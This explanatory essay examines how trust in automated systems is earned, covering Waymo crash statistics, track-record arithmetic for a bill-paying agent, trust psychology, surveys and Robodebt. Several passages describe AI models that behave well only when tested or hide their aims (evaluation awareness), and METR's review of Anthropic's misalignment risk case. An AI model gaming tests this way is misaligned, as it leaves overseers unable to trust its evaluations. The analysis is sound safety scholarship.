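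Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven about that first distance. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures through June, which show more than 270 million driverless miles, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse.

Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths, and the fleet's 270 million miles include a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Whether to include this crash is debatable because the Waymo was standing still, but the human benchmark includes deaths regardless of blame or legal liability. With one death counted, the 3 in the formula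 becomes 4.74 and the fleet needs about 435 million miles. The mileage through June was therefore too small to settle the comparison on deaths alone.

Because injuries are far more common than deaths, the evidence about them is much stronger. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's claim of 841 fewer injury-causing crashes. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,025 such crashes and Waymo had about 185. Chance might shift Waymo's count by about 27 in either direction, which would put the reduction between roughly 79% and 85%.

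Doubts remain about whether the comparison is fair, because Waymo published it about its own cars. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, made a separate study covering about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Some of the distortion probably favours the human drivers, because a person who scrapes a parked car may not report it. The benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more to erase Waymo's advantage in either analysis.

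### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too, while its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, as Sataua reports.

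The ban is consistent with the safety record. Injury statistics leave out incidents that hurt nobody, and even dangerous behaviour may barely change an average if the situation is rare. Suppose a car has one injury crash per million miles in ordinary driving, and a thousand times that rate inside construction closures, where it drives one mile in every 100,000. The closures raise its overall rate from 1 to about 1.01 per million miles. A passenger could reasonably ignore that increase, but a road worker in a closure faces the thousandfold rate.

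Waymo had already made corrective changes after similar incidents in May, which also led to an earlier restriction. Freeway rides returned gradually from late July. The department still found "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Millions of miles on open roads between May and November could not show whether the changes had worked, because testing them required encounters with construction zones. Before lifting the ban, the state wants Waymo to demonstrate that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

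### When a record stops supporting trust

The 3/*n* calculation applies to one system doing one kind of task, and a software update may produce a different system. Avižienis and colleagues class every modification during use as development, which can introduce new faults. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the 270 million miles.

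Setting the count back to zero after each update would be excessive, since most of a program usually stays the same. Engineers have to judge how much of the record still applies, because this can't be worked out from the count alone. The household agent's developer could gather some evidence by running the new version on last year's bills and investigating every payment where the two versions differ.

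The agent's track record is weaker evidence when the agent takes on a new task, even if its code hasn't changed. For example, a record of handling three hundred gas and phone bills is poor evidence that the agent can dispute a hospital invoice.

Failures of independence are harder to spot. The family's 300 payments may consist of 25 monthly payments to each of 12 suppliers. An agent that reads a supplier's invoice correctly the first time will probably read the next 24 correctly too, so the record may provide little more evidence than 12 independent trials. Twelve trials without an error rule out only error rates above about 22%, and this is the limit that applies when a new supplier sends a bill.

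Correlated mistakes also weaken backups. Suppose a second program checks each payment, and each program misses one forged invoice in 100. If their mistakes are independent, one forgery in 10,000 gets past both. If both run on the same AI model and the same forgeries fool both, the figure stays near one in 100. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-mode failures. Avižienis and colleagues describe a partial remedy called design diversity, in which two programs with separate designs do the same job. But having two different programs in each household doesn't help the bank much if 100,000 customers use the same pair and a faulty update stops all their rent payments on the same morning.

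The statistics can't show how a system will behave in real use if it behaves well only during tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software, exposed in 2015, that detected emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during them, so more laboratory tests would have produced more clean results. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to do this, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it, which is known as evaluation awareness. A household agent that took more care over practice invoices than real ones could pass any number of practice runs.

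### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the most capable AI models face all these difficulties at once. They also want to rule out disasters that have never happened, so they have no failures to count and write structured arguments instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published such an argument in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, was low. According to the report, the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report adds that even if such misalignment exists, safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

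The claim about unnoticed misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic concludes from each source that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Combining the evidence this way is sound only to the extent that the sources would not all mislead for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and concealed its aims might make several of these sources misleading at once. Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

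METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the success of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was "relatively lightweight" and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

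METR had given similar reasons before. In 2025, it judged sabotage by Claude Opus 4 unlikely, partly because of the model's limited capabilities. In early 2026, when reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness might make the results of alignment tests less reliable.

Limited capability is a good reason for confidence while it lasts. A family whose agent can spend no more than 50 dollars a month does not need to know much about its judgement. If the family raises the limit to 5,000 dollars, a year of harmless payments under the old limit is weak evidence, because the agent never had the chance to do serious damage. AI developers likewise increase the damage a system could do with each more capable model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that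 AI could greatly speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

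## How users come to trust a system too much or too little

METR's reviewers could read an internal risk report before judging Anthropic's models, but a family choosing an agent to pay its bills has only an advertisement, a friend's opinion and perhaps a few weeks of payments to go on. Psychologists study how people use such evidence to decide how much to trust a system, and why that trust often doesn't match how well the system works.

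In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe a loop in which a person's trust affects whether they use a system, using it shows them how it performs, and what they see changes their trust.

### How trust forms and changes

People differ in how much they trust a system even before they have seen it work. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises a 2015 model by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir that divides trust in automation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. Learned trust depends on what the person knows about the particular system, whether from before using it or from using it. According to *Trust in automated vehicles*, age, culture and personality affect drivers' dispositional trust, while the weather can affect their situational trust in a car.

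Suppose Ana tends to trust machines and Ben doesn't. When they start using the household agent, Ana will probably expect more of it. In the experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people rated their trust in automation on a five-point scale before they saw an AI system answer anything. For each additional point of trust, the accuracy people expected was about 8 percentage points higher.

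People who tend to trust are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high for complacency about automation noticed 53% of a system's failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

Circumstances then affect what Ana and Ben do. Ana has three children and little time for paperwork, while Ben used to be a bookkeeper and thinks he could do the job better. People rely less on a system when they are confident in their own ability, and that confidence can also change how they react to mistakes. In a study of a car navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

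Next, both see how the agent performs. A mistake reduces trust most straight away, but some of the effect lingers, and trust recovers only gradually after a repair. In experiments that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. Ana can give the agent earlier dates if it pays every bill two days late, but she can't make a similar adjustment if it occasionally pays the wrong company.

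Ana lets the agent pay, sees that the bills get paid and trusts it more. Ben goes back to paying by hand, so he learns nothing more about the agent that might change his mind. A small difference at the start can therefore lead two people to opposite habits with the same system. People also check a system less often when they trust it highly, so Ana's trust may keep growing while the agent makes occasional errors that she doesn't see.

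### What people base their trust on

Lee and See group the evidence people use under three headings. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended. Ana might trust the agent because it has paid forty bills correctly, because she understands that it compares each invoice with earlier ones, or because the bank offers it to save customers from late fees.

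These headings correspond to a 1995 account of trust between people by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who held that trust rests on the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. Ability corresponds to performance, integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts) to process, and benevolence to purpose. Lee and See acknowledge that automation has no intentions of its own, so they locate its purpose in its designers' intentions.

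Trust between people often starts with predictable behaviour and only later becomes faith in someone's motives. With a machine the order can be reversed, because a new user may have been told clearly what it is for but have no record of its performance. Ana's trust on the first day is based on the bank's description, but after a year it may depend mostly on how the payments have gone.

Trust is fragile when it has only one basis. If Ana knows nothing about the agent except its clean record, a single wrong payment removes her reason for trusting it. If she also knows that it has trouble with blurred scans, and the wrong payment came from a blurred scan, she can still trust it with clear ones.

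### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration, the match between trust and performance, can be good on average and still lead to poor decisions. Lee and See therefore add two further measures. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Someone's trust has poor resolution if they rate it 7 out of 10 for an agent that is right 60% of the time and only 8 out of 10 for one that is right 99% of the time. *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. Ana's trust has high functional specificity if she trusts the agent with gas bills but not with invoices in foreign currencies. It has high temporal specificity if she adjusts it when an update changes how the agent performs.

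To see why specificity is useful, suppose that 80 of every 100 bills are usual and 20 are unusual. The agent handles 97.5% of the usual bills and 60% of the unusual ones correctly. Ana handles 80% of each kind correctly.

| Who decides | Usual bills correct (of 80) | Unusual bills correct (of 20) | Total correct (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana decides everything | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| The agent decides everything | 78 | 12 | 90 |
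| The agent takes usual bills, Ana takes unusual ones | 78 | 16 | 94 |
| Ana takes usual bills, the agent takes unusual ones | 64 | 12 | 76 |

If Ana knows that the agent is right on 90% of bills overall and that she is right on 80%, she will hand over every bill. Both estimates are correct, but handing over every bill still leads to four more errors per hundred than necessary.

To get 94 bills right, though, she has to recognise the unusual ones. Each unusual bill she takes back from the agent adds 0.2 of a correct bill on average, because she is right 80% of the time and the agent 60%. Each usual bill she takes back loses 0.175. If she takes back 10 unusual bills but also 11 or 12 usual ones by mistake, she is back to about 90. If she checked bills at random and overruled the agent whenever she disagreed, she would do worse than if she left it alone.

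### Abandoning algorithms after seeing them err

Many people reject systems that perform better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with about 2,400 participants, that tested whether seeing a system make mistakes is one cause.

In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real former students had done, as a percentile of their class. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, some saw a statistical model's forecasts and results, and some did both. A control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus, a dollar for each of ten forecasts within five percentiles of the truth.

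The model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. But people who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not seen them. Their average confidence in the model was also lower, at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.1 in the other group. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger than the model's, made little difference to participants' confidence in themselves.

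Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In the four experiments that allowed a comparison, even these people chose the model less often than people who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four the difference could have been due to chance. The same thing happened when participants predicted American states' airline traffic, where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

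People seem less averse to algorithms when they have a little control over them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Small adjustments may make the forecasts worse, but they are likely to do less harm than abandoning an algorithm that forecasts better than people do.

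### Preferring advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them guess again. Some read that the advice came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm had averaged other people's guesses.

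Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice. If someone guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and then guesses 153, they have moved 10 of the 20 pounds, a weight on advice of 50%. The average weight was 45% when people thought the advice came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. Experiments on the popularity of songs and on romantic attraction had similar results. The team described the attraction experiment to 119 researchers, most of them specialists in judgement and decisions, who on average predicted that people would give more weight to human advice.

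When people estimated a person's weight from a photograph, even those who preferred the algorithm's advice used it too little. The person weighed 164 pounds, and anyone who had adopted the advice unchanged would have been almost exactly right.

### Following a faulty robot

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Paul Robinette and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led each of 26 volunteers to a meeting room. For half of them, the robot went into the wrong room first. While each volunteer was in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and a fire alarm went off. The robot then directed the volunteer to an unfamiliar exit at the back instead of the marked door they had come in through. All 26 followed it, including those who had just seen it make a mistake.

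*Overtrusting robots* (Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, 2021) cites this as an example of overtrust, along with an experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues in which a faulty robot made odd requests. Participants rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they carried out most of its requests, even when doing so damaged property or gave away private information.

In Salem's experiment, people's trust in the robot fell but their reliance on it did not, which is a reason to be cautious about the word "overtrust". The volunteers in the evacuation experiment may also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into a fire. Both experiments show that people will follow a faulty robot, but neither shows clearly what they believe about it.

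### What reconciles the experiments

The two papers on algorithms conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. In the 2015 experiments, people who had not seen the model perform also tended to choose it over a human forecaster, and aversion appeared among those who had seen it err.

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Most of the 2015 participants were choosing between the model and themselves, and people generally overrate their own judgement. Participants were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts. Logg and colleagues likewise found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people could choose their own estimate. They also found that professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did and were less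 accurate as a result.

Low self-confidence may also explain why the evacuation volunteers still followed the robot after seeing it make a mistake. They were in an unfamiliar building full of smoke, with little time to think, so they had little reason to trust their own judgement over the robot's. Conversely, when Dietvorst and colleagues made the forecasting task easier by paying for any answer within 20 percentiles of the correct one, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often.

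The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. If it is right, a family that sees the household agent misread a phone bill, which anyone can check, may stop using it for phone bills. They may still keep using it for tax forms after an equally bad mistake, because nobody at home feels able to fill in the forms.

### How experience of one task affects trust in another

Today's assistants do many jobs through one interface. *Belief Updating and Delegation* tested how this affects trust. Its 240 participants each completed ten exercises in grammar, ten in travel planning and ten in answering questions about pictures. Before each exercise, they chose whether to answer it themselves or leave it to an AI system. The researchers had scripted the system's answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Participants saw the correct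 answer each time and estimated how likely the system was to get the next one right.

Participants' expectations of accuracy carried over from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another person's started the next task about 3 to 4 points higher. The paper treats this as irrational because the accuracy levels were unrelated, but the participants could not have known that. Some carry-over is reasonable when the same system does both tasks, though it becomes a problem when the system is much worse at the new one.

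Older research found that distrust carried over less from one system to another. In the industrial simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Perhaps people judge separate machines individually but judge an assistant that does everything under one name as a whole.

Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have according to Bayesian statistics. This seems to conflict with the sharp loss of confidence seen in algorithm aversion. It also seems to conflict with *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), in which 75 people used a decision aid for 40 memory tests and the aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

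Working out how a rational person would react removes some of the conflict. Suppose Ana thinks the agent is right 90% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it get nine out of ten payments right. One more success should raise her estimate to 10/11, or about 91%, while a failure should lower it to 9/11, or about 82%. Failures *should* have more effect on people who expect success. Even if Ana reacts half as strongly as she should, a failure will lower her estimate to about 86%, which is still a much bigger change than a success would cause.

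A modest loss of confidence can also reverse a choice. In the first 2015 experiment, seeing the model's results reduced people's confidence in it to about the level of their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human forecasts. Someone who is already close to abandoning a system can therefore abandon it quickly, even if their beliefs change slowly.

### Trust and the quality of the result

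The people who did the grammar, travel and picture exercises saw the correct answer every time, but in office work there is often no answer to compare with. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model with an AI agent that would predict which employees would leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so they needed a stand-in for that information. Without guidance, the agent would construct one from some of the data and then use the same data to predict it, which gives a high but almost meaningless accuracy score.

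Fifteen participants produced a model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who made them noticed it. Participants who had trusted AI more at the outset were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect), but their work was no more complete or valid. With only 20 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and quality. It gives better evidence that people can be more confident without doing better work.

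Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven also left more to the agent than they had said they would, and none left less. They had been describing their usual work, though, and some may have behaved differently because the task was unfamiliar. Checking the agent's work also meant getting less done. The participants who understood their results best had finished only 30% of the assignment on average, compared with 76% for the others.

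### Whether explanations help

If users can't easily tell good output from bad, one possible remedy is to have the system explain itself. Lee and See suggested that information about a system's purpose, process and performance could make trust more appropriate, but warned that making it available would not be enough.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues, supports the warning. Participants received advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. People who saw explanations were more likely to accept the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In the bill example, explanations would make Ana more likely to let the agent decide everything, including the 20 unusual bills that she handles better.

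Information about a system's limits may affect trust differently from a justification of each answer. In *The more you know*, Kraus and colleagues (2019) put people in a simulated automated car that sometimes malfunctioned. Trust dropped temporarily after a malfunction, except among people who had received fuller information about the system beforehand. Their steadier trust may have been better calibrated because they already knew what could go wrong, or the warning may have made them too forgiving. Measuring trust alone can't determine which explanation is right.

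Explanations can improve calibration when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), which reports five studies where a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI system. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to follow, and explanations helped less when checking took more effort.

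If the household agent sends Ana a message such as "this payment fits your usual pattern", she has a reason to approve the payment but nothing to check. A picture of the invoice with the amount highlighted lets her spot a misread figure in seconds. It would not help her spot a forged invoice, because the picture would match the payment.

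## How institutions and culture shape public trust

Ana can compare a highlighted figure with an invoice, but she cannot inspect the agent itself. She doesn't have its code, and reading it would help her little, because the agent's behaviour depends on a model made of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules. Judging the agent by watching it work takes many months, and a mortgage applicant sees only one decision. By the same calculation used for the household's payments, one correct decision rules out only error rates above 95%, and the applicant may be unable to tell whether the decision was correct.

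Many people don't know there is anything to inspect. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, found that 90% of people used social media but 47% did not know it relied on AI. Published terms do not help much either, since "nobody reads the terms and conditions", as an expert at McGarry's workshop said.

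### Trust, confidence and the chance to refuse

People who can't check a system rely on it in different ways, depending on whether they had a choice. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) uses "trust" only for cases where a person considers the alternatives and takes a risk by choosing one, such as buying a used car or hiring a babysitter. He uses "confidence" for expectations people hold without considering alternatives, such as that a passing car won't leave the road and hit them. If things go wrong, people who trusted may regret their choice, while people who had confidence blame something outside themselves.

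The family chose to have the household agent pay its bills instead of paying them by hand. In Luhmann's sense, it therefore trusted the agent, and it may blame itself when the gas bill goes unpaid. The lodger made no such choice and only had confidence that the heating would work, so he or she will blame the family or the firm.

Luhmann thought that most people can't opt out of the large systems of modern life, so they can only "feel unhappy and complain about it". A woman whose benefit claim goes through a government computer program, for example, can't take it to another government. Luhmann expected a loss of trust to make people withdraw, by not investing or by putting off seeing a doctor, and a loss of confidence to make them feel alienated, which may have no immediate effect on the system. A benefits agency could therefore lose its claimants' confidence without any fall in claims.

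Confidence can also turn into trust if people gain a choice. Luhmann's example is elections, which let voters choose whom to depend on. A right to have a person decide the claim instead would give the claimant a similar choice, as long as using it didn't delay her payment for months.

### Where people meet the system

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) asks why people trust "expert systems" they know almost nothing about. These are bodies of technical and professional knowledge that organise daily life, such as medicine and aviation, not the computer programs of the same name. Part of his answer is that schools present science as nearly certain and leave its disputes for those who go on studying it. He also argues that people have few alternatives. Someone who dislikes fluoride can drink bottled water or move to another area, but refusing piped water altogether would be extreme.

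People meet an expert system at what Giddens calls its "access points", usually through its staff. He thinks the calm of a cabin crew probably reassures passengers as much as accident statistics do. Professionals also keep much of their work out of sight, partly because patients would trust a hospital less if they knew about every mistake on its wards. A bad experience at an access point can make people stop using a system if they can. For example, someone whose heating engineers keep failing to fix the boiler may learn to do it herself.

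Automated decisions change what an access point can offer. A loan officer who decided mortgage applications could explain a refusal and perhaps reconsider it. If a program decides, the applicant may meet an employee who sees only the result and a short reason on a screen. Even a kind and honest employee may know no more about the program than the applicant does.

### Stand-ins for evidence

When people have no direct evidence of whether a system is trustworthy, they go by signs such as a familiar name or an official stamp. The harder it is to get such a sign for an untrustworthy system, the more useful the sign is.

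A brand is good evidence that a system can be trusted when customers notice failures and can leave, because the firm then has a reputation to lose. If a bank's agent often paid bills late, customers would soon complain. The bank's name is much weaker evidence about faults that customers can't see, such as careless handling of their data. Advertising can also strengthen a brand without changing the product, and a bank can put its name on an agent it bought from a little-known firm.

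The reliability of a certificate depends on the test and on the tester's independence. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the tests and lowered emissions while they ran. If a company pays its certifier and can switch to another, the certifier has a reason to be lenient. Regulators have more power, since they can demand documents and impose fines, but they often need the industry's expertise. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded the plane in 2019.

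People want such assurances. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 83% agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as monitoring, human override and clear accountability. Approval by an independent third party was the least popular of the eight safeguards, at 74%. But respondents were judging safeguards in the abstract, and 83% of all respondents knew of no law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. People can't be reassured by a regulator they haven't heard of, even a good one, and they may be reassured by a law they don't realize is unenforced.

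Press coverage can reveal what a company hides. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the blood-testing company Theranos in 2015, but admiring magazine profiles had earlier helped build its reputation. Journalists seldom test a system themselves and often need the company's cooperation. They also report the unusual, so a robotaxi crash gets more attention than many uneventful rides.

The manner of staff is perhaps the easiest sign to fake, because firms can train it. A cabin crew who don't know their aircraft is badly maintained will be just as calm as a crew on a sound one. Staff conduct is better evidence when staff know how the system fails and are free to talk about it. A bank clerk who warns Ana that the agent misreads handwritten invoices gives her a better reason to trust the bank than a clerk who is merely friendly.

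### Trust, use and acceptance in surveys

Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 adults online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with at least 1,000 in each country. They asked "How willing are you to trust AI", sometimes about AI in general and sometimes about AI for healthcare, hiring or generating content. They also asked whether people accepted its use and how often they intentionally used AI tools.

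| Measure | Lowest answer that counts | All 47 countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "Somewhat willing" | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Acceptance | "Moderately" | 72% | 65% | 84% |
| Regular use | Every few months | 66% | 58% | 80% |

More people use AI than are willing to trust it. This may be partly because people think better of its abilities than of its effects. Of the respondents, 65% thought AI systems gave accurate and helpful output, but only 52% thought them safe and ethical. A student may use a chatbot for an essay and still not want an employer's program to read her job application. The high figure for acceptance also includes people who accept AI only to a lesser degree, since only a third of respondents reported *high* acceptance.

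Use and trust can move in opposite directions. In the 17 countries the team surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34% to 71%. Over the same period, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43%, and the share who were worried rose from 49% to 62%. Each survey had different respondents, so these figures show trends in the population rather than individuals changing their minds.

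Low concern about AI in a country does not necessarily mean high trust. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. A median of 34% were more concerned than excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. South Koreans were the least worried, with 16% more concerned than excited, compared with 50% of Americans. Yet fewer than half of the South Koreans in the Melbourne survey were willing to trust AI.

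*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community and 77% worried that data centres would raise electricity costs. These figures measure acceptance of data centres, and someone who opposes one may still use a chatbot every day.

### Culture and rival explanations

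Culture can be a poor explanation for differences in trust between countries, as Japan's results in the Melbourne survey suggest. Only 28% of Japanese respondents were willing to trust AI, the lowest figure except for Finland's 25%, even though commentators often trace a supposed Japanese ease with robots to Shinto beliefs about spirits in objects or to friendly robots in comics. The share willing to rely on AI had also fallen from 43% to 21% in two years, too fast for a change in religion or folklore to be the cause. Japanese respondents may tend to choose the middle of a scale, but they presumably did so in 2022 too, so that habit would not explain the fall.

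Finland and Norway are both rich Nordic countries with fairly high trust in government, but Norwegians were about twice as willing as Finns to trust AI. National wealth and a broadly shared culture explain little of this gap. Norwegians also rated current AI safeguards higher (4.3 out of 7, against 3.3), and more of them had some training in AI (42% against 31%).

People in richer countries trust AI less, but across the whole sample, people who placed their household in a high income group were about twice as likely to trust it as those in a low one. This contradicts the simple theory that poorer people trust AI more because they have more to gain from it.

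Differences in who was sampled may explain some of the gap in trust between emerging and advanced economies. In India, 87% of respondents had a degree, and across the survey 52% of graduates were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% of everyone else. If only 15% of the Indian sample had been graduates, and the same 13-point difference applied, India's figure would drop from 76% to about 67%, still far above the average for advanced economies. Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education, but those controls cannot account for the views of people who never go online.

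The evidence that exposure to AI builds trust is mixed. People with AI training were much more likely to trust it (60% against 37%), but people who already trust AI may be the ones who sign up for training. Trust also fell between 2022 and 2024 while use grew. Hungary had the lowest rate of training of all 47 countries, at 19%, and only half its people used AI regularly, but more than half were willing to trust it.

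Views of institutions predicted trust best. In the team's statistical model, the belief that laws and organisations were adequate had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and 0.11 for knowledge of AI. The first figure is probably inflated by the survey questions, because asking whether companies and governments will use AI in the public interest is close to asking whether one trusts AI, and a person in a hopeful mood will say yes to both. The researchers warn that their data cannot establish causes.

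Trust in government does not fully explain trust in AI either. Pew found that 89% of Indians but only 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, yet Greek trust in AI was about average in the Melbourne survey. Confidence that someone competent is in charge of AI, whether a ministry, a hospital or a company, fits the evidence better than national culture or trust in government alone. Culture may still influence whom people regard as competent.

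### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people it believed it had overpaid. Their entitlement depended on their income each fortnight. The scheme took a person's annual earnings from tax records and, where it had no better information, spread them evenly across the year.

Suppose Maya earned 26,000 Australian dollars in six months, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over the year gives 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing. The program flags her as having hidden earnings and owing money, and she has to find old payslips to show otherwise. Although the arithmetic is correct, the method is wrong for anyone with irregular work, and such people are likely to need benefits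 for part of a year.

By the time a court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people and collected 751 million of it.

Several of the sources people usually rely on in place of direct evidence had failed. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful without new legislation. In 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, published a report that broadly accepted the accuracy of the debts on the information then available, and the government used the report to defend the scheme. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman and that a minister had abused his power by using information about claimants in the media to discourage criticism. People who relied on the Ombudsman or the newspapers could therefore have been wrongly reassured about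 the scheme.

The access points failed too. Early letters did not explain the averaging or give the number of the dedicated helpline, and some of the agency's own staff told their managers that the debts were wrong. People who had received debts told the commission that they feared dealing with Centrelink, the government's welfare service, and had lost faith in government. This testimony comes from the people the scheme treated worst, so it can't show how far trust fell among Australians in general. Those who received debts could not take their claims elsewhere, so many had to keep dealing with an agency they no longer believed.

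People blamed the agency behind Australia's Robodebt scheme more than the computer program. This was reasonable, because officials chose the method and kept defending it, much as the Post Office did with its Horizon accounting system in Britain. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister when the royal commission reported, called the scheme a "gross betrayal", a term that fits the conduct of officials better than it fits a calculation.

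Damage to trust in an agency does not necessarily spread to trust in AI. Australians' average willingness to rely on AI fell from 3.9 to 3.5 out of 7 between the two Melbourne surveys, a period that largely covered the Robodebt commission's hearings and report. But it also fell from 4.0 to 3.6 in Canada, which had no equivalent of Robodebt, and by more in Germany.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

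Few people will ever meet an engineer from an AI company, so its chief executive is the closest they have to an access point. In November 2026, several of these executives argued in public about whether people should hand decisions to AI systems far more capable than themselves. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems. Supporters of this view compare it to driverless cars, arguing that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical.

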